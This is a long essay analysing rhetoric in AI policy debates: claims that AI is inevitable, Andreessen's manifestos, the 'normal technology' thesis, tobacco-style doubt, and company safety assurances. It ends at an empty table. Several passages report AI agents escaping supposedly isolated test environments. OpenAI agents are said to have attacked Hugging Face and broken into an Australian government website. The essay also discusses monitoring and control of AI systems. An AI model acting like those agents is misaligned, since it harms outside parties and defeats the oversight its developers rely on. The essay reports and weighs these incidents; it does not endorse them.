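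In a second study, 203 students judged a possible rise or cut in their tuition fees. The researchers varied the size and likelihood of the change. Again the students' opinions moved towards whatever seemed likely, but only when the change was big enough to matter to them, so those with something at stake were the most ready to talk themselves into an outcome.

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies comparing people's responses in the days just before and just after an expected change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it was in force. Ontario smokers recalled having done a smaller share of their earlier smoking in certain outdoor places after smoking was banned there. Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably just after his inauguration than just before. These findings are more convincing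 than a questionnaire about an imaginary law because the events were real. But Laurin couldn't randomly assign people to live with a ban, so other events in those few days might have had some effect, though she tested several alternative explanations.

Certainty seems to matter more than high probability. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) found that people viewed a restriction, such as a lower speed limit in cities, more favourably than a comparison group did when told it was definitely coming, but less favourably when told there was still a chance it would not happen. If people respond to AI the same way, "AI is inevitable" could make them more accepting, while "AI is very likely" could make them fight it.

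None of these studies was about AI, and no well-known experiment has tested the same question about AI. Researchers could easily run one by telling some people that superintelligence is certain, others that it is likely and others nothing, then asking how much they want it and whether they would support a law to delay it. The results might differ from the earlier ones, because an election or a smoking ban has a set date, while AI arrives gradually. Americans have heard for years that AI is unstoppable, and most still told Reuters/Ipsos that AI companies do too little to prevent harm. This suggests the claim has not made most people content with how the industry behaves, though nobody knows what they would think if they had never heard it.

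### Warnings that present the future as fixed

People who fear AI can also make the future sound settled. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three camps, looking at the future it described, the interests and values it favoured, the role it gave to science, and how much power to change things it attributed to people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments stop it. Marc Andreessen wants AI to develop as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is concerned with present harms to marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three presented the future as fixed unless people adopted the writers' own remedy, which was a global halt for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen and community control for DAIR.

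Saying that AI will cause a disaster unless people stop it is nearly the opposite of saying that they can't stop it. MIRI asks for an international "off switch", so its readers learn that they can do something. Oldenburg and Papyshev's finding is better described as a narrowing of choices, because each text they studied offers one way out and treats the others as useless or harmful. That is a fault, but a different one from telling people that nothing they do will matter. Their evidence is also limited to one text for each camp, and they say that they can't explain how such ideas reach policymakers.

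Some warnings present disaster as unavoidable. On 1 April 2022 MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a post announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy, on the grounds that humanity would not solve the problem of controlling AI. Because of the date, some readers took it as a joke, and he has since campaigned for an international halt. But a reader who took the post seriously would have had as little reason to support a safety law as someone who believed that AI could not be stopped.

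The AI Now Institute adds that warnings about an AI race can speed it up. People who believe that AI will be all-powerful may conclude that the US has to keep it out of China's hands.

### Five questions for the genie

Dally's remark about the genie is well supported if it refers to algorithms that are already public. It gives little support to the idea that governments can't limit future systems, which depend on scarce chips. Dally testified as Nvidia's chief scientist, so the senators knew who was speaking and could work out that Nvidia earns more when people build more AI. The source is harder to see once politicians and journalists repeat the idea as common sense.

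People who are told that AI cannot be stopped tend to become resigned. Resignation is reasonable when nobody can change the outcome, as with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. It is not reasonable when a company has yet to train a model, because the company could still decide not to and a government could still forbid it.

The claim that AI cannot be stopped does worst when judged by its effect on how people see their options. People who believe it won't bother to compare licences, chip controls, a pause or a ban on particular uses, because all of them will look futile. The claim changes how people choose between these options without removing any of them, which fits Joseph Raz's description of manipulation.

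Someone who sincerely believes AI cannot be stopped has a reasonable defence. If a pause is impossible, people who campaign for one are wasting effort they could put into rules that might pass, and telling them so helps them. Blumenthal may have been doing this, since he went on to propose rules. The defence is weaker for a speaker who says AI is inevitable without saying what people can still decide.

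It is harder to know whether such speakers care if the claim is true, but their other statements offer a clue. Leach notes that industry witnesses described AI as inevitable and also warned that anything more than light regulation would hold it back. A witness could reconcile the two with the China argument, that regulation would slow American companies but not the rest of the world, though that needs its own evidence. A company that really thought no one could slow AI might still oppose a safety law because of the cost, but it would have no reason to warn that the law would stop progress.

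## Accelerationist essays and the labelling of critics

Talking about the people who think AI is dangerous, like calling AI inevitable, is a way to avoid arguing about whether it is. Marc Andreessen, an investor who co-wrote the first popular web browser, did a good deal of this in two essays in 2023. He is probably the best-known accelerationist, someone who holds that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that restraint does harm. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), he had influence with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was about to be a star guest at Schumer's forum on AI.

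### Baptists and bootleggers

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) explains the fear of AI with an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported Prohibition in the 1920s because they thought alcohol was ruining the country, while bootleggers made fortunes from the ban. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear disaster from AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept smaller competitors out. He adds that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too.

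Andreessen uses these labels to argue that a sincere reform can end up serving the companies it was supposed to restrain. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis and which, he says, left the biggest banks much bigger. The argument doesn't need the labels. Like David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, it depends on what a particular bill contains. But the contents of a bill have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, as Andreessen partly admits when he says that bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right".

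He also says that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and promises to judge their arguments on the merits. His first reply to the extinction argument is that AI is only mathematics and code, so it has no more desire to kill anyone than a toaster has. That misses most of the worry, which is about systems that pursue a goal someone gave them in ways nobody intended. The OpenAI agents that probably attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need to be alive to do it. His second reply is that predictions of catastrophe are unscientific because the people making them don't say what would prove them wrong. This is a fair challenge, and people who warn about AI ought to answer it.

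A few paragraphs later, Andreessen returns to his critics' motives, which he says he would "normally not do". He claims that people who build AI and also warn about it are boasting about how important their work is, that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that others have joined a cult. These explanations could cover almost anyone who worries about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton, who gave up his job at Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. Andreessen asks people who warn about AI what would falsify their view, but nothing they did could falsify his account of their motives.

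In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs followed one of the links behind the claim that universities pay people to attack AI. It led to a Stanford project whose researchers had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he isn't defending his own side. He also points out that Andreessen never questions his own motives, though he will get richer if AI succeeds. Andreessen does at least disclose this interest at the end of the essay, where he says that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can.

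### The cult

Andreessen writes that California has produced thousands of cults and that "AI risk" has become one of them. To support this, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform the world and reward the faithful, and inserts references to AI in square brackets throughout. For example, he glosses "dramatic events" as AI bans and airstrikes on data centres.

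The same exercise works on his own writing. In both essays he says he has come to bring "the good news". In the second he predicts an "intelligence takeoff" that will carry humanity to "unimagined heights", and he calls the thinkers he recommends patron saints. Since this method can make both sides look like cults, it can't be used to determine which side is mistaken about AI.

Andreessen still has a point that people in a close community can talk each other into things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. He had some grounds for saying so, since one of his links leads to a former researcher's disturbing account of her time at MIRI. His remark that cults can turn violent looks less fanciful now that police have linked the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the same Bay Area community, to several killings. But all this concerns a fairly small circle.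 It can't explain the worry among the academics in Katja Grace's survey unless most of them got it from that circle, which he doesn't try to show.

### The list of enemies

The October essay, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), contains much less argument. Andreessen declares that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and life for six decades. He lists the campaign's names, starting with "existential risk" and including "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He says that the enemies are bad ideas and "not bad people", yet he also accuses elites of a "nihilistic wish" for "more suffering and death".

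404 Media replied that he was attacking a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology in general. That criticism fits his claims about a demoralization campaign, but he has a real case against the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a new technology until someone shows that it is safe. He uses the example of nuclear power. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity, even counting nuclear accidents, so more people died in countries that feared reactors and burned coal instead. This is probably the best argument in either essay, and it doesn't depend on treating critics as enemies. It shows that precaution can be a terrible mistake, but not that it always is. Leaded petrol and asbestos are examples where more precaution would have prevented harm.

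He gives no argument about existential risk, but lists it alongside things his readers already dislike. He then says that people who hold such ideas suffer from "ressentiment", a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage, and need help to escape a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". Telling critics that they are bitter teaches them nothing about AI. The habit has continued at his firm, where Danco (2025) wrote in *Builders, Solvers and Cynics* that October that "anti-tech sentiment" didn't deserve more airtime but was interesting, and asked which "value systems or psychological drives" lay behind it.

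The manifesto has a reading list instead of citations, and one of the names on it is John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand. Gary Marcus, who doesn't believe superintelligence is imminent, complained that the list names 56 allies and nobody who disagrees (Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*). That isn't quite right, because the list includes Bertrand Russell, who spent much of his old age warning that nuclear weapons could wipe out humanity.

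### Is delay a form of murder?

The manifesto's most quoted claim is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". Andreessen mentions car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI could fix.

Critics object when people who warn about AI make doubt look shameful or fatal, as Jack Clark did when he compared AI to a creature in the dark. Andreessen does the same when he calls deaths caused by slowing AI a form of murder. A reader who wants companies to test a model for six months before releasing it may have good reasons, but to keep her view she has to accept that she is a kind of murderer. On a pressure account, this is manipulation in much the same way as the doctor's show of disappointment, though the accusation is far heavier. A campaigner who called any acceleration of AI a form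 of murder would rightly be accused of fear-mongering.

Andreessen's use of "murder" is also too broad. If failing to bring about something that would save lives is murder, then so is investing in cryptocurrency, as Andreessen's firm does, with money that could have bought mosquito nets.

Even without the word "murder", the argument is serious, because delay does sometimes kill. Critics of American drug regulation have long argued that thousands of people died because regulators were slow to approve beta blockers, which help people survive after heart attacks. But delay also sometimes saves people. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children in other countries. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* notes that Andreessen doesn't use "murder"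 for deaths that come from a lack of oversight.

Whether a testing rule saves lives overall depends on how many lives the system would save, how long the rule would delay it, and how many people it might kill if nobody tested it. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 20,000 lives a year, and a law requires three months of testing first. The delay would lead to 5,000 deaths. If one model in 50 has a fault that testing would catch and that would otherwise kill 300,000 people, testing saves 6,000 lives per model on average, and the law does more good than harm. If only one model in 100 has the fault, testing saves 3,000 lives and the law does more harm than good. Nobody knows the real figures, which is a reason to find them out and not to claim that any delay leads to more deaths overall.

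Some evidence of AI's medical benefits is starting to appear. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with the help of AI found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual method, in which two radiologists read each scan. The result doesn't yet show how many women will live longer. The trial also used a specialised program, which most proposals to slow AI would not affect. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Fortune (2023) similarly asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives that AI might end. He could answer that general models may speed up medical research, so a pause would delay cures nobody can yet name. That is possible, but his claim that slowing AI would lead to deaths would then rest on a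 forecast, as do the warnings he dismisses.

### Fourteen texts, coded sentence by sentence

Most commentary on Andreessen's essays comes from people who had already taken a side. Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to be more systematic in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology to solve complex social problems.

He began with 19 people who have direct power over AI. They included the heads of the five leading companies in generative AI, partners at large venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and the chief executive of Nvidia. He then searched for blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017, and found 32. To get a manageable set, he kept the seven authors who had written the most on the subject and had done so often, and took two texts from each.

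He labelled individual sentences with codes. Twelve codes mark aspects of the doctrine, such as a utopian future or technology as the engine of progress, and matching codes mark sentences that contradict them. Ten more record how the author responds to a concern about AI, for instance by acknowledging, refuting or dismissing it. Each code counts once or twice, depending on how central he judged it. A text's adherence score is its total for the doctrine minus its total against, per 1,000 words, so a 1,000-word text with 10 points for and 5 against scores 5. He also measured balance by dividing the smaller total by the sum of both, which here gives a third. Zero means completely one-sided, and a half means an even split.

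Both of Andreessen's texts came out as extreme and one-sided. The manifesto was the only one of the 14 texts that acknowledged no concern about AI, and it had the most dismissive sentences. The texts varied a great deal, and a 2023 speech by Dario Amodei, for example, scored strongly against the doctrine. In the 13 texts that acknowledged risks, the authors always followed with a move that favoured technology, usually another technical fix. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one.

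The finding about the manifesto is easy to believe because anyone can check it against the text, but the scores need more caution. The method counts refuting a concern as support for the doctrine, so a careful rebuttal raises a text's score, though only half as much as a sneer does. It also gives technical fixes double weight, even where a technical fix is the right answer, as with a security flaw in software. Pérez-Urbina calls the scores rough guides and says he can't show what effect the texts had on anyone. He seems to have done the coding alone, and he describes his paper as "anti-TSD", meaning opposed to the doctrine he was measuring. Two texts per author are also too few to show a trend in an author's beliefs.

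The biggest gap is that he had nothing to compare the texts with. Every manifesto may be one-sided. If he had also coded 14 texts by people who warn of catastrophe, using a mirror-image list of codes, readers could see whether executives dismiss objections more often than their critics do. One of his categories, the "Cult of Technology", comes from a book by Kentaro Toyama. He defines it more carefully than Andreessen defines his cult, but the word disparages people in a similar way.

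### How "doomer" became a campaign word

In the June 2023 essay, Andreessen already used "doomer" for people who fear extinction, people who fear hate speech and misinformation, and people who expect machines to take their jobs. Using one label for all three groups makes it easy to answer the most extreme and ignore the rest.

The mood in Washington shifted in 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. In August, David Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the leading models were becoming similar in ability and none was pulling ahead. Unlike most uses of "Doomer", his came with an argument that people could check.

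By then someone had opened an X account called "Doomers are dumb". *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, links it to the network of Leading the Future, which Andreessen helps to fund. (A sockpuppet is an account run under a false identity.) The account appeared ten days after the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, filed its founding papers in July 2025, and at first it posted ordinary jokes. In October, around the time Build American AI began to campaign in public, it switched to AI and started arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", who had begun posting about AI the same day. The dates alone don't prove who was behind the account, and Johnston runs The Midas Project, the watchdog to which Model Republic belongs. But the influencers that Model Republic traced were sharing articles against "AI doomers" during the same period.

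Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that the Innovation Council, a group set up to support Republican candidates in the 2026 midterms, had published web pages calling concerns about jobs, energy use and safety "hoaxes". The pages later disappeared from its site. David Sacks had publicly welcomed the group.

Labelling critics doesn't seem to have worked very well on voters. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported a week before the election that the AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and counts 40 of 41 local ballot measures that went against the data centre industry. Data centre disputes are often about electricity bills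 or water, so these results don't show that the public fears extinction. They do show how badly a single label fits the critics. Gage divides AI politics into six factions, at least three of which want tighter control of AI for different reasons.

### What Andreessen's defenders can say

Readers can tell that a text called a manifesto, in which paragraph after paragraph starts with "We believe", is not neutral analysis. Political writers have always named enemies, and readers know to allow for it. James Pethokoukis, who interviewed Andreessen in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* for Faster, Please!, said he had yet to find a word in the manifesto that he disagreed with. An essay can do good by putting into words what many people already think.

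The optimism also looks sincere. On 1 January 2026, Andreessen's firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), more than two years after the conversation first aired, and he has put $25 million into a super PAC with the same aims. The spending is weaker evidence of sincerity because the belief is also profitable for him, but there is no sign that he privately thinks otherwise.

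Above all, he is right about the past. Researchers working with the World Health Organization estimated in 2024 that vaccination had saved 154 million lives in 50 years. Someone who thinks AI could do comparable good has good reason to be impatient with people who want to slow it down, and to say so angrily.

### Five questions for the two essays

Andreessen's evidence is best where he uses the fewest labels. On jobs, he explains step by step why machines that replace workers have also tended to lower prices and create new work, and even Jacobs praises the passage for addressing the question. He also answers the objection that history may be a poor guide if AI can do everything people can. He gives little or no evidence for his claims about a cult and about murder.

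Both essays do well on disclosure because he signed them, his firm published them, and any reader can find out what the firm invests in. "Doomers are dumb" gave its readers none of this information.

Hope is a reasonable response to the record of vaccines and electricity. Contempt for worried people and guilt about imaginary victims are harder to justify, and a reader is likely to bring them to the next warning she hears, whoever gives it and whatever the evidence.

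He accepts that misuse by criminals and terrorists is a real risk, and he recommends enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. Otherwise he presents a choice between full speed and something dreadful, whether a world government that watches every computer, stagnation, or victory for China. He doesn't treat licensing, testing before release or a short pause as options a sensible person might consider.

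Whether he cares if his claims are true is a question about his state of mind. On Noggle's account, he would not be manipulating his readers if he believes they ought to feel this way. On Klenk's account, it depends on why he chose the labels. He already had two reasons for calm to give readers, that AI has no desires and that the warnings can't be tested. If he wanted to show readers those reasons, he could have used the space to strengthen them. He doesn't say in either essay what would change his mind.

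## A sceptical argument made in the open

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, share Andreessen's doubts about superintelligence but rely mainly on argument. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades and while remaining under human control.

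### The argument

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish stages of AI progress that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption comes when people and organisations start using the products, and the largest effects come later, when those users reorganise their work around them. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference use programming as an example. The language model is the invention, a code editor with AI in it is the product, and the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with it.

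Each stage has its own speed limit. A better model may appear within months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, train staff, satisfy regulators and work out who is liable for mistakes. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings, which took decades. So rapid progress on tests of AI ability doesn't imply equally rapid effects on the economy.

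Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control advanced AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match what its makers intend. A model can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster when it writes a persuasive email, so the main defence has to be email filters and alert recipients rather than the model's training. Similarly, a company worried that an AI system will misbehave can restrict which files and accounts it can reach, monitor it, and keep a way to switch it off. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision.

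Narayanan and Kapoor advise reducing uncertainty through research and building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms did billions of dollars of damage on the early internet, software makers paid people to report flaws and got better at fixing them, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. To guard against biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. They think drastic restrictions designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But their case doesn't count against laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes, as a reviewer noted on Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship.

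### What they concede

They wrote in 2025 that they couldn't be certain of their predictions and were describing what they saw as the median outcome. They conceded more the following year, after the journalist Derek Thompson replied to them. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with them about the economy. Growth was about average, American unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment was rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. But he thought AI's risks were abnormal, because it keeps gaining abilities that even its developers didn't foresee, and that these risks justified "extraordinary" regulation.

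Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accepted that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They also said that the arrival of AI-assisted cyberattacks would not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. Restricting access to the strongest models might help for a while, but models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so the delay is of little use unless someone uses it to improve defences.

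In this argument, an intervention is more extraordinary the more of three features it has: it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, it burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more extraordinary the intervention, the stronger the justification it needs. A testing law that a legislature passes after debate is therefore less extraordinary than an emergency order requiring the same tests.

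### Where critics disagree

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, published the main reply from people who expect catastrophe, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. The resulting systems could do things that Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out, and control methods designed for weaker systems might fail.

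Much therefore depends on whether AI can automate AI research. In August 2026 two policy analysts, Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but said it was less clear how much this would speed up AI development or create severe risks. That month Narayanan and Kapoor's page *At a glance* listed an essay arguing, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases can show that agents still fall short, but we can't infer from them how long that will last.

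The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a more direct test of the claim about control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary computer security failure, which better security can fix. But the security that failed was a leading developer's, and its agents broke into another company during a test. Because this happened during a test, it also counts against their remark, quoted in TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*, that AI's risks arise when it is deployed and not when it is developed.

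Other sceptics responded to the incident by criticising the language of the debate. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public discussion and that both the panic and the hype relied on broken metaphors. Talk of rogue minds may well mislead people about how these systems work, but changing the metaphor wouldn't change what the agents did.

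Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A system that wins debates would refute the second prediction only if its listeners then acted against their own interests. Still, both predictions are testable, unlike Andreessen's claim that his critics had joined a cult.

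Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, as the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises it, that policy shouldn't rest on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, because they aren't based on anything like the data that insurers use. They are right about the data, but a government that rejects a rule is also making a bet. Suppose a licensing rule would cost society $10 billion if AI turns out to be normal, and would save $190 billion, after its own costs, if it doesn't. On average, the rule is worth having if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that AI isn't normal. If better defences had already removed most of the danger, so that the rule would save only $40 billion, the chance would have to be above 20 per cent. Resilience does weaken the case for restrictions, as they say, but policymakers still have to judge how likely the danger is.

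### The trouble with "normal"

The essay does well on most of the five questions. The evidence for slow economic change is good, and even Thompson accepts it, but the evidence that people can keep control of much stronger systems is thinner. Both men sign their work and list their affiliations. Kapoor's include Mozilla, which has long campaigned for open-source software. That is relevant because he opposes restrictions on models that anyone can download, and his disclosure lets readers take it into account.

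They consider more options than Andreessen does, including chip controls, licensing and testing before release. But at one point they narrow the choice to two, saying that policymakers can either invest heavily in resilience or be forced into extraordinary measures later. A government could do some of both, as their remark about buying time implies.

The question about emotion is harder because of the title. Watters (2026) points out in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that calling AI normal is a rhetorical move. In an interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still felt "pretty abnormal" to him. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* that "normal" is the wrong word for the view that machines may be able to do much of what people do within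 decades.

Readers who remember only the title may become calmer than the essay justifies. Alberto subtitled *How to Think of AI as a Normal Technology* "Stop worrying about the AI apocalypse". TechTarget used the idea to play down Anthropic's warnings about its model Mythos, arguing that they came from controlled experiments rather than real-world use. But anyone would hope to discover such a danger in experiments before release.

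On Klenk's account, it matters whether Narayanan and Kapoor chose the word for its effect or to show readers their reasons. They explain it at the start of the essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they warned people who had come round to their view after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 model that they might not have understood it. They asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product release changed their minds. If Narayanan and Kapoor had cared only about winning converts, they would have welcomed these people instead of questioning them.

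A sceptical argument made in the open might still be wrong. In 1862 the physicist now known as Lord Kelvin calculated that the sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, and said it could not shine for many millions more unless it had an unknown source of heat. It did have such a source, nuclear fusion, and the sun is more than four billion years old. Kelvin misled many people about the sun's age, but he didn't manipulate them, because he had shown them how he reached his answer and what would overturn it.

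### Doubt as a political tool

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considered how people might misuse arguments like these. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which has another aim, such as avoiding regulation. He admitted that the line isn't always clear and that someone can have both motives for making the same statement.

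His model was the tobacco industry's response to research linking smoking with cancer. Companies told the public and officials that the science was unsettled, so governments shouldn't act. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo. Other industries later used the same strategy on acid rain and global warming. Exxon publicly cast doubt on the link between fossil fuels and global warming while its own scientists were confirming it.

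Baum found only hints of this in the debate about superintelligence. Sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and much of the discussion took place politely in academic journals. But some AI researchers had a motive to play down grand predictions, because the field had lost funding when earlier ones failed, and executives had a motive to avoid regulation. Baum thought politicised doubt about AI could be especially effective, since many of the people who understand the technology best are also building it. He also acknowledged that the sceptics might be right, and that companies might express concern merely to look responsible.

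In *October Newsletter*, Baum introduced a companion paper that concentrates on preventing false beliefs from spreading, since they are hard to correct once people hold them. Baum's observation that sceptics weren't running campaigns is out of date, because by 2026 the AI industry had super PACs and someone was probably paying influencers to share articles against "AI doomers".

### When experts really do disagree

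The comparison with tobacco is weakest on the state of the science, because likening every AI sceptic to a tobacco lobbyist assumes that the danger of AI is already established. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, a company that called the question open was misrepresenting the evidence. It is still accurate to call the risk of AI catastrophe an open question. Many researchers, including a large share of those in Katja Grace's survey, take the danger seriously, while Yann LeCun and others do not. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), which the Federation of American Scientists helped to write, also describes persistent disagreement about where AI is heading. No documents have come to light in which an AI company privately accepts a risk of catastrophe that it publicly denies.

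But tobacco companies also argued that governments should wait until scientists were certain, which is a bad argument even when the doubt is genuine. Governments often require tests because nobody knows whether something is safe, and Baum warns that by the time anyone is certain about superintelligence, it could be too late. Narayanan and Kapoor instead treat uncertainty as a reason to gather evidence and strengthen defences, but a lobbyist who quotes them to show that no safety law is needed would be making the tobacco companies' argument.

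An industry can also use sincere doubters. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, argued in the 1950s that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. He was a pipe smoker and a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but he probably meant what he said. His hypothesis was worth testing, and it turned out to be wrong. His reputation made his argument far more useful to tobacco companies than their own press releases.

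### Signs of good faith

Sceptics arguing in good faith usually say what would change their minds, disclose who pays them, and answer the strongest opposing argument. Narayanan and Kapoor do all three, though unevenly.

Critics can check Kapoor and Narayanan's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. They found that the prompt was thousands of lines long and Google hadn't released the code, but they still said the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods. That was an awkward admission for people who expect change to be slow. The following month, however, they published an essay called *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, whose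 "won't" is much more confident than "we cannot be certain".

They disclose their affiliations and that they are writing a book on the subject, so readers can see their professional stake in the idea. They have become better at engaging with opponents. The 2025 essay did not answer the case for superintelligence point by point because, they said, doing so would have made the paper several times longer. Since then they have compared their view with *AI 2027* and answered Thompson at length, noting that he had been vague about which restrictions he wanted and that they had filled in the details themselves. They also name measures that both sides support, including transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

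A paid campaign could imitate some of this by signing its articles and mentioning an opposing argument or two before dismissing them. But it would be much less likely to publish predictions that might embarrass its client, or to tell new supporters that they had been persuaded for a bad reason.

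## Company assurances about safety

When an AI company says it has safety under control, people know who is making the claim, but the company holds nearly all the evidence. Anyone can check Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, whereas in August 2026 nobody outside OpenAI could have known that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. People therefore have to judge a company's assurance by its wording and by the company's past behavior.

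### Admitting a risk and moving on

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looked for rhetorical moves shared by two otherwise different essays that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published within weeks of each other in autumn 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about 1,000 words long and prophetic in tone, while Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is ten times as long and hedged like a scientific paper.

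One technique is "qualified acknowledgment", in which the writer admits a risk but fits it into an optimistic story, so the admission changes nothing. Sam Altman concedes that the coming age "will not be an entirely positive story", but in the same sentence he calls the upside so tremendous that "we owe it to ourselves" to work out how to handle the risks. He treats job losses the same way, naming the worry and then saying that he has no fear people will run out of things to do and that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

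Amodei explains that he had avoided writing about AI's benefits partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists. He lists five things that limit how fast AI could speed up science, such as the pace of physical experiments, and then predicts, among other things, a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett argues that the disclaimers make the predictions more believable without making them more modest.

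Careful writers hedge too, so Barkett offers a way to tell the difference. An admission is substantive if it narrows the claims that follow, introduces a different course of action, or still matters by the end. In a press release, "The model makes mistakes, so we have cut off its access to your files" would pass this test, while "No system is perfect, but we take safety seriously" would not. Amodei's limiting factors arguably pass, because they are part of the reason he predicts a tenfold speed-up in biology rather than a hundredfold one.

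The choice of texts also makes both men look more optimistic than they are. Amodei talked mostly about risks before he wrote that essay, and he returned to them in January 2026. Barkett doesn't accuse either man of bad faith, and suggests that companies in their position are drawn to this kind of writing whatever their leaders intend. Two essays aren't enough to establish that, and Barkett acknowledges that a close reading can't show whether anyone felt reassured.

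### Promises that nobody could break

A vague promise is soothing because the listener fills in the details. Barkett points out that "we" in both essays sometimes means humanity and sometimes means the company. Saying that "we" owe it to ourselves to handle the risks therefore doesn't commit anyone in particular to doing anything.

An outsider can test a promise by trying to describe an event that would break it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, has contained some promises for which this is much easier than for others.

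| What Anthropic promised | What would break the promise |
|---|---|
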